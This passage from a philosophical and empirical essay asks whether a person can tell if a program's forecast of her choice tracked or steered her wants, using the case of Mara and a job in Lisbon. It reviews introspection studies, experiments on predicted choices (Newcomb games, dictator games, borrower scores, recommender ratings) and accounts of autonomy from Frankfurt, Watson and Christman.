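People seem fairly reliable about the choice itself when it matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 per cent of the swaps, and others in which people were better at catching changes to opinions they held strongly. Mara will not forget that she turned down Lisbon, and if she clearly wants to stay, there is little reason to doubt her when she says so. She has more reason to worry if she was nearly indifferent, because people most easily accept false reports about those choices.

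### How much each consideration weighed

To check whether someone reports her weights accurately, researchers need a measure of them that does not depend on her word. Morris and colleagues estimated them from a long series of choices. Each participant chose 100 times between two homes to rent, or between two films, described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the standard model, the value of a home $h$ to a person is

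$$V(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\, x_i(h)$$

where $x_i(h)$ is how well the home scores on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that attribute counts for her. The model then makes her more likely to choose the home with the higher value.

Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20, and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth about 0.72 to her, and one that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth about 0.58, so she should usually choose the first. Someone with the two weights reversed should choose the second. A hundred choices between varied homes can reveal the weights quite precisely, though a single choice reveals little.

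Many people take shortcuts when choosing between homes. Some base the decision on a single attribute, some give equal weight to every attribute they care about, and some consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers also fitted models of these shortcuts and found that only 40 per cent of people used the full method. Earlier studies of self-knowledge assumed that everyone used it, so they probably underestimated how well people knew how they were making their choices.

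After the last choice, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between each person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

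These results alone would not trouble Bem, because people could have worked out their weights by watching themselves choose. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of a new set of participants with someone from the earlier studies. These observers saw all 100 of the other person's choices, pressed the same buttons, and answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. They earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. Even so, their average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. (Researchers have looked for introspection in language models with similar comparisons.)

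The gap between people and observers counts against Nisbett and Wilson. They would have expected people to do well here, since the attributes were in plain view and were plausible reasons for choosing a home, but they would have expected the observers to do just as well. The result would surprise many specialists. Of 147 decision scientists asked to predict the average correlation for homes, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44.

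Self-interpretation could still explain the gap if people had other information about themselves. Someone may remember looking for a flat last year, or know that she would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and sex. These findings weaken the objection but don't rule it out, since you can know that you hate small homes without having rented many, and a stranger of your age and sex may love them. Carruthers could add that people were interpreting the feelings they had while choosing, which observers could not see.

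The result suggests that Mara may well be able to tell if she complied mainly because resistance seemed pointless. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and afterwards they had a list of the attributes in front of them. Mara will have no such list, and she may not like to give "I was tired of arguing with a program" as a reason. People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would do well, so her feeling that she knows herself is little help in judging how far to trust her report.

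### What set the weights

Suppose two people in such an experiment both give kitchen quality a weight of 0.6. One has loved cooking since childhood. The other cared little about kitchens until last month, when a series of advertisements persuaded her that a good one would change her life. They make the same choices and both report 0.6. Their reports are equally accurate, and neither contains anything about childhood or advertisements.

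The same holds for Mara. Let $w$ be the weights she accurately reports, T the hypothesis that the forecast tracked her want, and S the hypothesis that it steered her. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid w)}{P(S \mid w)} = \frac{P(w \mid T)}{P(w \mid S)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(S)}$$

If tracking and steering are equally likely to leave her with these weights, the first fraction on the right is 1, and her report does not change the odds between them. Even if she knew through introspection exactly how much the choir counts, she would be just as uncertain about why it counts that much.

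Some weights do make one history more likely. Suppose she gives the most weight to being a person who stays put, an idea she had never cared about before she read the forecast. That would be more likely if the forecast had steered her. But she would be inferring this from her weights and what she knows of her past, and her friend could infer it too after hearing the weights from her.

If Mara says she remembers wanting to stay before the forecast arrived, an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, gives a reason to be cautious about that memory. In studies of this kind, people write an essay against their own opinion. If they believe they were free to refuse, their opinion typically moves towards the essay's. Bem and McConnell also asked people what their opinion had been a week earlier, when the researchers first measured it. The comparison group remembered correctly,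 but those whose opinions had shifted said they had held their present opinion all along.

If steering works in the same way, Mara will remember having always wanted to stay, whether or not she did. A memory of having been undecided would be more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 in 100 people with a long-standing want say they always had it, that 80 in 100 people steered by a forecast say the same, and that everyone else says they were undecided until they read the forecast. Then "I always wanted to" multiplies the odds of tracking by only about 1.2 (95 divided by 80), while "I was undecided until I read it" multiplies the odds of steering by 4 (20 divided by 5).

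She might instead notice the change as it happens. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would test for something similar. Researchers can use subtle visual cues to alter how people weigh attributes, and the effects would be hard to guess in advance. If people could report how their weights had changed, introspection would be the most likely explanation. But they could do this without knowing that a cue was responsible. Similarly, Mara may feel her interest in Lisbon fade on Monday evening, but before blaming the forecast she would still have to rule out the argument she had on the phone that afternoon.

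Sometimes we seem to know at once what caused a response, as when someone jumps at a loud bang. Nisbett and Wilson could say that she is relying on a very safe theory, that loud bangs make people jump. Even if she knows the cause directly, it came only a fraction of a second before the jump, whereas a preference that forms over a week has many possible causes, and a person's upbringing has been affecting them for decades.

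She also can't find out by imagining that the program had said "accept". She would respond with the wants she has now, as she does when her friend tests her with a second forecast, so a forecast that had steered her wants would look like one that had only tracked them.

Outside evidence can do better than introspection because it need not depend on what she wants now. The most direct kind is a measure of her weights from before the forecast. If she had made a hundred choices between imaginary jobs the week before, a researcher could estimate her weights from those choices and compare them with her weights now. If they hadn't changed, that would be strong evidence against steering. A change could have come from the forecast or from something else that happened that week.

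To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers would have to give different forecasts at random to many people in Mara's position. If 70 per cent of those who read "decline" turned the job down, and 50 per cent of those who read "accept" did, then at least 20 in every 100 people would decline after reading "decline" and accept after reading "accept". They would make up at least 29 per cent of the 70 who declined after reading "decline". Their share could be as high as 71 per cent if other people did the opposite of what they read, because those people's choices would hide part of the effect. If Mara knew nothing else that set her apart from these people, the chance that the forecast changed her decision would be between 29 and 71 per cent.

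If she wrote to her sister before the forecast that she couldn't imagine living anywhere else, the forecast is much less likely to have steered her. The program may well have based its forecast on that message.

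## Experiments in which people meet a prediction of their own choice

Researchers have tested how people respond to predictions of their own choices, though the choices were smaller than whether to accept a job offer. They have told people that a system had already predicted which of two boxes they would take, or shown them a forecast just before they divided some money or rated a television programme. Most of these experiments record only what people did or said, so a change in behaviour may not mean that their preferences changed.

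### Newcomb's problem for three dollars

The best-known puzzle about being predicted is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You see an open box containing 1,000 dollars and a closed box, and you may take the closed box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

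Causal decision theorists say you should take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always gets you 1,000 dollars more. Evidential decision theorists say you should take only the closed box, because doing so is the best evidence that you are about to be rich. People who take only that box nearly always find a million dollars in it, while those who take both nearly always find it empty. Prelec's Calvinists reasoned similarly when they did good works as a sign that God had already chosen them.

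Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had people play a small version of the game for real money. They recruited 1,305 participants across four online studies. In the three studies that used boxes, Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing, depending on the prediction.

| | Prediction: Box B only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
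| Take Box B only | 3 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 4 | 1 |

In Study 1, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In Study 2, which had 601 participants, the figures were 45 per cent for AI and 15.3 per cent for a random generator. Some of the AI group first chatted with a language model instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, and to end by claiming to know what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference, with 42 per cent of those who had it taking only Box B.

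These studies used no real prediction algorithm. In Study 1, for example, the "AI" always predicted "Box B only". The results therefore show how people respond to being told that an AI has predicted their choice, whether or not it could have done so.

They also need a correction for people who would have given up the dollar anyway. With a random wheel, one-boxing (taking only Box B) gives up a dollar for nothing, yet between 15 and 26 per cent of people did it. Naito and Shirado say that the shift to one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. These figures seem to count everyone who one-boxed in the AI groups. About 43 per cent of people in those groups did, at a cost of a dollar each, so the average loss was 43 cents out of a possible 4 dollars or 1 dollar. But about 18 per cent of people in the random groups also one-boxed, so the AI label itself cost people only about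 25 cents on average.

### Why people took one box

Naito and Shirado think the AI label led more people to reason evidentially. To check this, let $p$ be the probability you give to the system's having predicted your choice correctly. By evidential reasoning, the two options are worth

$$V(\text{B only}) = 3p \qquad\qquad V(\text{both}) = p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

Taking only Box B is better if $p$ is above two thirds. (With Nozick's million dollars, $p$ only has to be above 50.05 per cent.) After choosing, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly, and the average estimate was about 62 per cent. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth 1.86 dollars and taking both is worth 2.14, so even by evidential reasoning the average participant should have taken both. The people who took one box did not trust the AI significantly more than those who took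 two.

Naito and Shirado propose that one-boxing also depends on *internal coherence*, the tendency to do what one anticipates doing. Someone who sees her anticipated act and her actual act as unconnected learns nothing about Box B from what she does. But in their model, even perfect coherence would not make one box the better choice at 62 per cent. It would bring the average person close to indifference, and random variation in people's choices would have to account for the remaining one-boxing. The model fits the choices better than the alternatives they tried, but it has separate coherence values for the AI and random groups, so it could fit a difference between the groups even if coherence were not the cause.

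Some participants did give evidential reasons. One normally preferred a guaranteed reward but thought that, with an accurate AI, only committing to Box B would pay. Others were trying to defy the prediction. Of the six one-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote, three said they had expected the AI to predict the cautious choice and had done the opposite. Under the rules of the game, their expectation was a reason to think Box B was empty. We can't tell from six selected quotations how common this was, but they show that we can't assume everyone who took one box was going along with the AI. People who liked taking risks also chose one box more often, as one would expect if some of them saw Box B as a gamble.

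Study 3 used three imagined situations instead of the boxes. In one, you have had an interview with a company that makes an offer only if it predicts that you won't interview elsewhere. It has already made its decision, and now a second company invites you to an interview. The other situations concerned a mobile data coupon and freelance work. People gave up the extra benefit in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when human experts had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI. One participant declined the second interview to avoid "jeopardizing" the first company's offer. The participant seems to have thought the decision was still open, which would be a misunderstanding of the situation rather than evidential reasoning.

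None of this suggests that people's preferences changed. Someone who takes one box because she expects it to contain 3 dollars still prefers more money to less, like the agent that took 5 dollars because it had proved that taking 10 would pay nothing. Naito and Shirado also note that participants rarely said they chose an option because they preferred it.

### Did the predictions fulfil themselves?

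In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds. For about half of them, the system predicted "Box B only" in every round, and for the rest it always predicted "both boxes". After each round, players learned what it had predicted and what they had won. The system's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although it never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an arbitrary prediction brings about what it predicts.

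Money explains the pattern at least as well. When the system always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B earned nothing, saw that taking both would have paid a dollar, and so had a reason to switch. One-boxing fell, as it would have if the researchers had left Box B empty without mentioning a prediction. Players also didn't see the prediction until after each choice, so they could only guess it from earlier rounds.

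The other group gives a better test, because people in it earned more by defying the prediction. The system always predicted "Box B only", so Box B always held 3 dollars and taking both boxes paid 4. If predictions tended to be self-fulfilling, more people should have taken only Box B as the rounds went on. The share stayed about the same, and was about 49 per cent in the last round, judging by the reported accuracy figures. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the group in which people earned more by doing what was predicted.

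Naito and Shirado also point out that when the system always predicted "both boxes", 30.6 per cent of people still took only Box B in the fifth round. That is about twice the share in Study 2's random groups. But some of them may have been trying to change the system's later predictions. Nobody had told them that the predictions were fixed, so giving up a dollar now might have seemed a sensible way to get 3 dollars in Box B later. This would be ordinary causal reasoning about a repeated game, although it would not explain why people took only Box B in a round they knew was the last. A comparison group that saw the same sequence of empty boxes, with no mention of prediction, would show how much of the change came from money alone.

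### Forecasts shown before the choice

Mara read her forecast before she decided, so her case is closer to the experiment in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), which had 754 participants. Each player received 200 points, worth 2 pounds, and decided how many to give to a stranger. Economists call this the *dictator game* because the stranger has no say. Unlike Naito and Shirado, the researchers used a real predictive model, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions. It used facts such as a player's age, income and number of siblings to predict whether she would give up to a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. In testing, its predictions were right about 62 per cent of the time.

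Some players saw a forecast of what they would do, such as send between 51 and 100 points, and others learned only that they would not receive one. In a third group, whether players saw the forecast depended on an "expert", an earlier participant who regularly used AI tools and had tried the model. If the expert had found the model unhelpful, players were told so and saw no forecast.

| What players saw | Average share given |
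|---|---|
| No forecast | 35.8% |
| A forecast | 31.5% |
| A forecast from a model the expert had approved | 31.7% |
| No forecast, because the expert had rejected the model | 29.1% |

Gorny and colleagues had expected people to move away from their forecasts. They reasoned that people like to believe they have free will, and that doing something other than what a machine predicts helps them to believe it. But players who saw a forecast did not depart significantly further from the predicted range. They gave less within it. Among players whose gift fell in the predicted range, those without a forecast gave 46.8 per cent on average, close to an even split, while those who saw one gave about 5 points less. (This comparison is a little uncertain, because seeing the forecast may have affected who ended up in the range.)

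Predicting a range is a poor test of defiance, because a player can change her gift by a quarter of the total and still fulfil the prediction. The range may also have given players an excuse to send less. A player who would have sent 100 points, and then reads that she will send between 51 and 100, may feel that 60 is also normal.

The last row of the table makes it harder to attribute the drop to the forecast. Players who saw nothing because an expert had rejected the model gave the least, even though they had no forecast to follow or defy. Perhaps they were annoyed that a stranger had decided what they could see. If so, some of the players who did see a forecast may also have given less out of annoyance.

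Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the unpleasant urge to win back a freedom that seems to be under threat. Gorny and colleagues measured how prone players were to it. In an exploratory analysis, they found that forecasts lowered gifts by about 3.8 points relative to the predicted range among the more reactant half. These players could also have proved the model wrong by giving more, but giving less saved them money, so their choice may not have been defiance.

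According to Gorny and colleagues, Hannah and others (1975) gave people a personality test and then had them choose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the researchers said that the test had predicted the remaining choices, and described the predictions as having low, medium or high accuracy. People who were told the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than people who were told it was low. The researchers had invented the predictions and paid participants the same amount whatever they chose, so participants lost no money by defying them. The study suggests that people can become more defiant when they are told a prediction is more accurate, but by itself it gives no reason to think that anyone came to like a different design.

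### Scores that another person has seen

Predictions about people often go to someone else, such as a lender or an employer. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied what happens when people also learn the prediction about themselves. An investor could keep 10 units of money or send them to a borrower, who would receive 30 and choose how much to repay. A model trained on earlier players predicted from a questionnaire whether the borrower would repay more than 10, which would give the investor a profit.

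All 566 participants were borrowers, and those in the forecast groups decided how much they would repay under each possible prediction before learning which one was theirs. Their answer for the actual prediction then determined the payments. Because the borrowers answered before either prediction could change what they wanted, their answers give researchers evidence that Mara cannot get by imagining a different forecast after the event. However, the borrowers saw the two predictions side by side, which may have suggested that they ought to give different answers.

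| Who made the prediction, and whether the investor saw it | "Will repay more than 10" | "Will repay 10 or less" |
|---|---|---|
| Model, not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Model, seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Human experts, not seen | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| Human experts, seen | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction repaid 12.15 on average. High predictions from the model therefore raised repayments and low ones lowered them, even when the investor had not seen the prediction.

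Repayments changed mainly when the prediction was wrong about the borrower. Bauer and Gill used a survey question to classify people as inclined to return favours or not. Those inclined to return favours repaid 13.73 without a prediction, but only 9.49 when the model predicted they would repay 10 or less and the investor had seen this. Repayments by those less inclined rose from 9.41 to 12.46 when the prediction was favourable. Correct predictions had no significant effect. The classification is rough, matching what borrowers did without a prediction in only 63 per cent of cases, but the pattern fits the idea that a forecast changes little when it describes what a person would have done anyway. The model's accuracy was 19 per cent higher when borrowers knew their scores, so someone who later looked only at accuracy would have been misled.

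The predictions may have changed borrowers' beliefs about the investor without changing what the borrowers wanted. Bauer and Gill also asked borrowers how much they thought the investor expected back. The average answer was 12.56 without a prediction, and 5.79 when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction from the model and invested anyway. Borrowers seem to have reasoned that an investor who ignored such a warning couldn't be counting on much, so they could keep more money without letting the investor down. Once Bauer and Gill took these beliefs into account, the predictions had almost no further effect on repayments. This is some evidence for the explanation, but borrowers reported their beliefs after deciding how much to repay, and may have adjusted them to justify the decision.

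When the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction from a human expert rather than the model, borrowers thought that the investor expected only 6.37, but they repaid 12.03, almost as much as with no prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw ignoring an expert as an act of kindness that they ought to repay. Borrowers did believe that investors trusted human experts more than the model, although investors in fact trusted them about equally. The same forecast can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on what it implies about someone else's motives.

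### Ratings of a programme just watched

Recommender systems often show viewers a prediction of the rating they will give. Gediminas Adomavicius and his colleagues tested whether this prediction affects the viewer's own rating. In two of the three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), people watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards. The predicted rating, which the researchers could raise or lower, shifted people's own ratings towards it. In the third experiment, which examined the effect within individuals, the effect was proportional to the change in the predicted rating.

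Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In the standard examples, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. Here the size of the shift also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the last number they had seen.

This could be steering, if the predicted rating makes viewers like the programme more, or it could affect only the number they report. A viewer who mildly enjoyed a comedy has to turn that feeling into stars, and if she trusts the system, she may choose four because it predicted four. Without the prediction, she might have given three and enjoyed the programme just as much. The effect of reliability also fits this second explanation, because a trusted system seems a better guide to how people use the scale.

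What people do afterwards is better evidence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, write that earlier research had found effects on people's economic behaviour as well as on their ratings, and Bauer and Gill cite a study in which recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for a product. But someone may pay more for a song because she takes a high predicted rating as a sign that she will like it, in which case her belief about the song has changed but her taste in music has not. To test whether her taste had changed, researchers could let her listen to the song several times and then, weeks later, offer her a choice between it and others with no ratings shown. A lasting change can't be assumed, because in the choice-blindness experiments the effect of defending a swapped face had gone after two weeks.

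### People who forecast themselves

A forecast can also affect the person who makes it. For his 1980 paper *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people by telephone whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Almost half predicted that they would. When a caller later made the request, about 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with about 4 per cent of those who hadn't.

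In these predictions, people greatly overestimated how generously they would have acted if no one had asked them to predict. But making a prediction brought their behaviour much closer to it, which is why Sherman called the errors "self-erasing" in his title.

Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues applied the idea to voting. Shortly before the 1984 American presidential election, they asked students whether they expected to vote, and all of them said yes. About 87 per cent then voted, compared with 62 per cent of students who had not been asked. The study was small, and an effect of 25 points from a single question is hard to believe. In 2003 Smith, Gerber and Orlich reported an attempt to replicate it with a much larger and more representative sample of voters in a presidential primary. They found no evidence that asking people to predict whether they would vote increased turnout.

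Asking people what they intend or expect to do seems to have a small effect on whether they do it, across many kinds of behaviour. Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests of such questions and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish, and a later review of health behaviour by Miles and colleagues (2020) found a smaller one. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and little support for the leading explanations of why asking works.

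Velleman would expect a result like this, because he thinks people are inclined to do what they expect of themselves. But his theory doesn't explain why the effect should be larger for desirable behaviour. A simpler explanation is that people who are asked whether they will vote think about whether they ought to, and their answer partly states what they approve of. The question may remind someone of a want she already endorses. If she votes as a result, her forecast affected her behaviour by helping her act on a want she had before she was asked.

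### What decides between conforming and defying

Trust in the forecaster doesn't determine whether people follow a prediction or defy it. Claims of accuracy made people in Hannah's experiment more contrary, while predicted ratings influenced people more when they thought the predictions were reliable. This may be because the forecasts seemed to be about different things. "You will rate this four stars" sounds partly like information about the programme, which a viewer can accept without feeling that anyone has restricted her freedom. "You will pick the left-hand card" is only about the person, who can easily show that it's wrong by picking the other card.

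Rewards also affect what people do, and their effect can look like a response to the prediction itself. In Study 4, people moved towards the prediction only when it paid them to. The more reactant players in the dictator game departed from their forecasts in ways that left them with more money. To measure a preference for conforming to or defying a prediction, researchers would have to make both equally profitable, as Hannah's flat payment did.

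When someone else has seen a forecast of a person's behaviour, the person may also respond to what that observer now expects. Bauer and Gill's borrowers appear to have responded largely to the investor's expectations. But their repayments also changed when the investor had not seen the forecast, so those expectations cannot be the whole explanation.

An average may also hide a mixture of people who conform to a prediction and people who defy it, because their effects cancel out. Gorny and colleagues' finding on reactance may reflect such a mixture, but a study in which each person chooses only once cannot show who belongs to which group. Bauer and Gill's method could, because it records each person's answer to both forecasts.

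Mara gains no money by matching her forecast, and no one else has seen it. In both respects she resembles Hannah's participants, who tended to choose against the prediction. But they were choosing between card designs, and she has a week to choose where to live. If the Lisbon company had seen the forecast and offered her the job anyway, she might conclude that it hardly expected her to accept. She would then find it easier to decline, even if she wanted the job just as much.

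## Tests of whether a want is one's own

By the end of the week Mara may be sure she wants to stay and still wonder whether the want is her own. Philosophers have proposed several conditions a want must meet to count as a person's own, mostly in debates about free will and personal autonomy. Their usual examples are people with cravings, but the conditions also apply to someone who has read a forecast of their own behaviour.

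### Four tests

The best-known condition is *higher-order approval*. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wants about their own wants. In his account, a person makes a want her own by wanting it to be the one that moves her to act. He compares three addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants to act on that want rather than on the craving. When he gives in, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his wants he acts on.

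Wanting to have a want isn't enough to make it one's own. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can know what they feel. He does not want to take it, and he may not crave it at all.

The *answerability* test counts a want as one's own if one can defend it with reasons one accepts. Gary Watson gave a version of this in 1975 that separated what a person desires from what she values. He took her values to be the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in it. Wallace holds a similar view, according to a review of his book *Normativity and the Will*. He thinks a desire becomes autonomous when we affirm what it aims at, even if we don't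 affirm the desire itself.

John Christman added a condition about a desire's history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his 1991 version. In that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

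Christman later shifted the question from the process to its result. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) quotes his 2009 version, which covers a person's basic values and commitments. One of these is authentically hers unless, on reflection, she would feel and judge that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life. She must reflect on it in a variety of conditions, knowing how it arose, with nothing distorting her reflection.

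The *opposite-forecast test* comes from the causal difference between tracking and steering, not from the debates about autonomy. Mara's want to stay passes the test if she would still have wanted to stay after the program predicted "accept", with everything before the forecast unchanged.

| Test | Tracking | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Passes | Passes | Fails, since she has no want to stay |
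| Answerability | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| History | Passes | Sometimes passes | Fails |
| Opposite forecast | Passes | Fails | Fails |

### Mara's results

If Mara is complying, she has no settled want to stay, so she has nothing to approve of or defend. One can also ask whether she wanted her tiredness with the program to decide the matter. If she did, her wish for a quiet life was her own, but it wasn't a wish to stay.

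In the tracking column, Mara is assumed to stand by the want that the program detected, but a program can also detect a want that the person rejects. Watson describes a man whose upbringing alone makes him reluctant to move away from his family and guilty at the thought, though he doesn't judge that he ought to stay. If Mara were like that, the forecast would have tracked a real want of hers, but the want would still fail the answerability test.

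Under steering, Mara is glad to be moved by her attachment to the choir, and she can defend it. But giving reasons is easy, and people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing faces they had turned down. Watson's condition is somewhat harder to meet because, as he warns, a desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. Mara should therefore check whether she still accepts her reasons a month later.

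A steered want can fail one version of the history test and pass another. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits that someone's view of a trait can differ from her view of how she got it. He writes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. Similarly, Mara might love her life at home but hate that a company's program had a part in it. If she would have resisted the program's influence had she noticed it, her want fails the 1991 version. It can still pass the later one, since she may accept the want despite its history.

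Only the opposite-forecast test separates steering from tracking, and Mara can rarely run it on herself. Even an outsider who knew all the facts could get a misleading result. Suppose the forecast "decline" created her want to stay, but a forecast of "accept" would have alarmed her into ringing her sister, who would have talked her into staying. Her want passes the test because she would have wanted to stay either way, even though the forecast created it. Or suppose that for years she had mildly wanted to stay, and a forecast of "accept" would have changed her mind. Her want then fails the test, although the forecast "decline" did not create it.

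In both cases, it would be better to ask what she would have wanted without any forecast. That question has a weakness too, since she might have decided to stay that week anyway. Christman mentions that irrelevant accidents can affect what would have happened, which is a general problem with such tests.

### Why approval should count

Watson objected to Frankfurt that a want about a want is still only a want. An addict may crave a drug and also want to stay clean. If he wants the latter want to prevail, that adds another want to one side of the conflict, but it doesn't explain why that side should represent *him*. He might not care which of his second-order wants prevails, and the same could happen at every higher level.

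Frankfurt had anticipated the regress objection. He thought that someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire, so no further question arises. Watson replied that ending the series of higher-order wants by refusing to continue it is arbitrary. He added that if the commitment is what matters, a person can commit herself directly to a course of action, which makes the higher-order wants unnecessary. Quante partly defends Frankfurt, arguing that his strong language about commitment was meant to stop the regress, not to describe how people ordinarily exercise their autonomy.

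Watson also thought Frankfurt had the order wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which course is most worth taking, and only then, if at all, which of their desires they want to move them to act. This fits both transparency and Mara's case, since she thinks about the choir and hardly ever about her desire to sing in it. If she judges the choir worth staying for, she will normally also want that desire to move her.

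One can ask Watson in turn why a person's values should have any more authority than her wants. He answers that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can reject some only by relying on others. That is a good reason to identify a person with her values as a whole, but not with each value individually. If Mara began to value constancy only after she read the forecast, it would have to fit with the other things she cares about before it could have much authority.

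### Approval that the forecast produced

A forecast that changes what Mara wants may also change what she approves of. For example, she might read "decline", come to think of herself as a loyal person, and approve of her attachment to home because it is loyal. Her approval would then not be an independent check on the want, because the forecast caused both.

Some philosophers compare two people who are now psychologically identical, one who formed her values over many years and one who acquired them overnight through manipulation. Many people feel that only the first is autonomous, although both would approve of their wants and defend them in the same words. This comparison is the main argument for considering how a person came to have a want.

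But Mara has to judge the history with the values she has now. If the forecast made her value loyalty, she may be grateful when she learns this. Christman's requirement that she reflect in a variety of conditions helps, because she could think about the job again after a weekend in Lisbon, or with a friend who believes she should go. A single forecast is also unlikely to have changed all her values, so she can judge the new one by the old ones. If it had replaced them all, no test that relies on her own judgement would detect the change.

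Quante thinks the history test is too weak for another reason. On the reading he finds most charitable, a trait fails the test only if the person is so deeply alienated from it that she can hardly present a settled sense of herself to others. Mara could be uneasy for years about how she came to want to stay and still not be that alienated. Quante prefers to treat a trait as a person's own until someone raises a specific challenge to it. This seems sensible for Mara, who needn't investigate the origin of all her wants but has a specific reason to look into this one.

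### All wants have outside causes

Mara did not choose her home town, her sister or her ear for music. If outside causes made a want less her own, she would have no wants of her own, so it is hard to see why a want shaped by a forecast should be less her own than one shaped by her childhood. Watson similarly argues that kleptomaniacs' stealing seems unfree because their desire to steal operates independently of what they value, and that this would be so even if the desire arose at random.

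Frankfurt's willing addict raises the same difficulty for the opposite-forecast test. He would take the drug whether or not he approved of his craving. Frankfurt still thinks he takes it freely, because he wants his craving to be what moves him.

The objection seems right about ownership. Suppose a friend tells Mara that her sister is ill and will need help, so Mara wants to stay. If he had told her that her sister was well, she would have wanted to go. Her want depends entirely on what he said, but nobody would call it his. The opposite-forecast test therefore shows where a want came from, and a want that fails it can still be the person's own.

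But how the forecast influenced her does matter. Unlike her sister's illness, a prediction that she will stay is not a reason to stay. If the prediction only reminded her of the choir, the choir is her reason, and the want is no more suspect than one she formed after hearing a song on the radio. If the prediction made her feel that the matter was settled, so that she never thought properly about the job, it inhibited her reflection, and the want fails Christman's conditions.

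If the forecast led her to want what it predicted, its success is no evidence that the program understands her, and she should be more careful with its next prediction. She should be more careful still if the company gains when she does what the program predicts.

### Choosing by what people like you come to prefer

A forecast can also be about what someone will want after a choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and experiences that change their core preferences. Having a first child may do both.

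Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's argument about the first kind. To choose rationally between two outcomes, you need preferences based on information about them. You normally form these preferences by imagining what each outcome would be like for you, but you cannot do this properly for an experience unlike any you have had. You can rely on data about other people instead, but Paul thinks the resulting preference is inauthentic and alienates you from your own choice. So you cannot make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

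Friedman doubts that one needs to know exactly how an experience feels to form a rational preference about it, since no one has to be mauled by a shark to rationally prefer to avoid it. She also doubts that relying on data makes a preference inauthentic. Friedman thinks that if a woman badly wants a child, the want is hers whether she has had it for as long as she can remember, formed it after meeting her nephew or got it from the statistics. Answerability supports Friedman here, because the woman may accept the statistics as a good reason for wanting a child.

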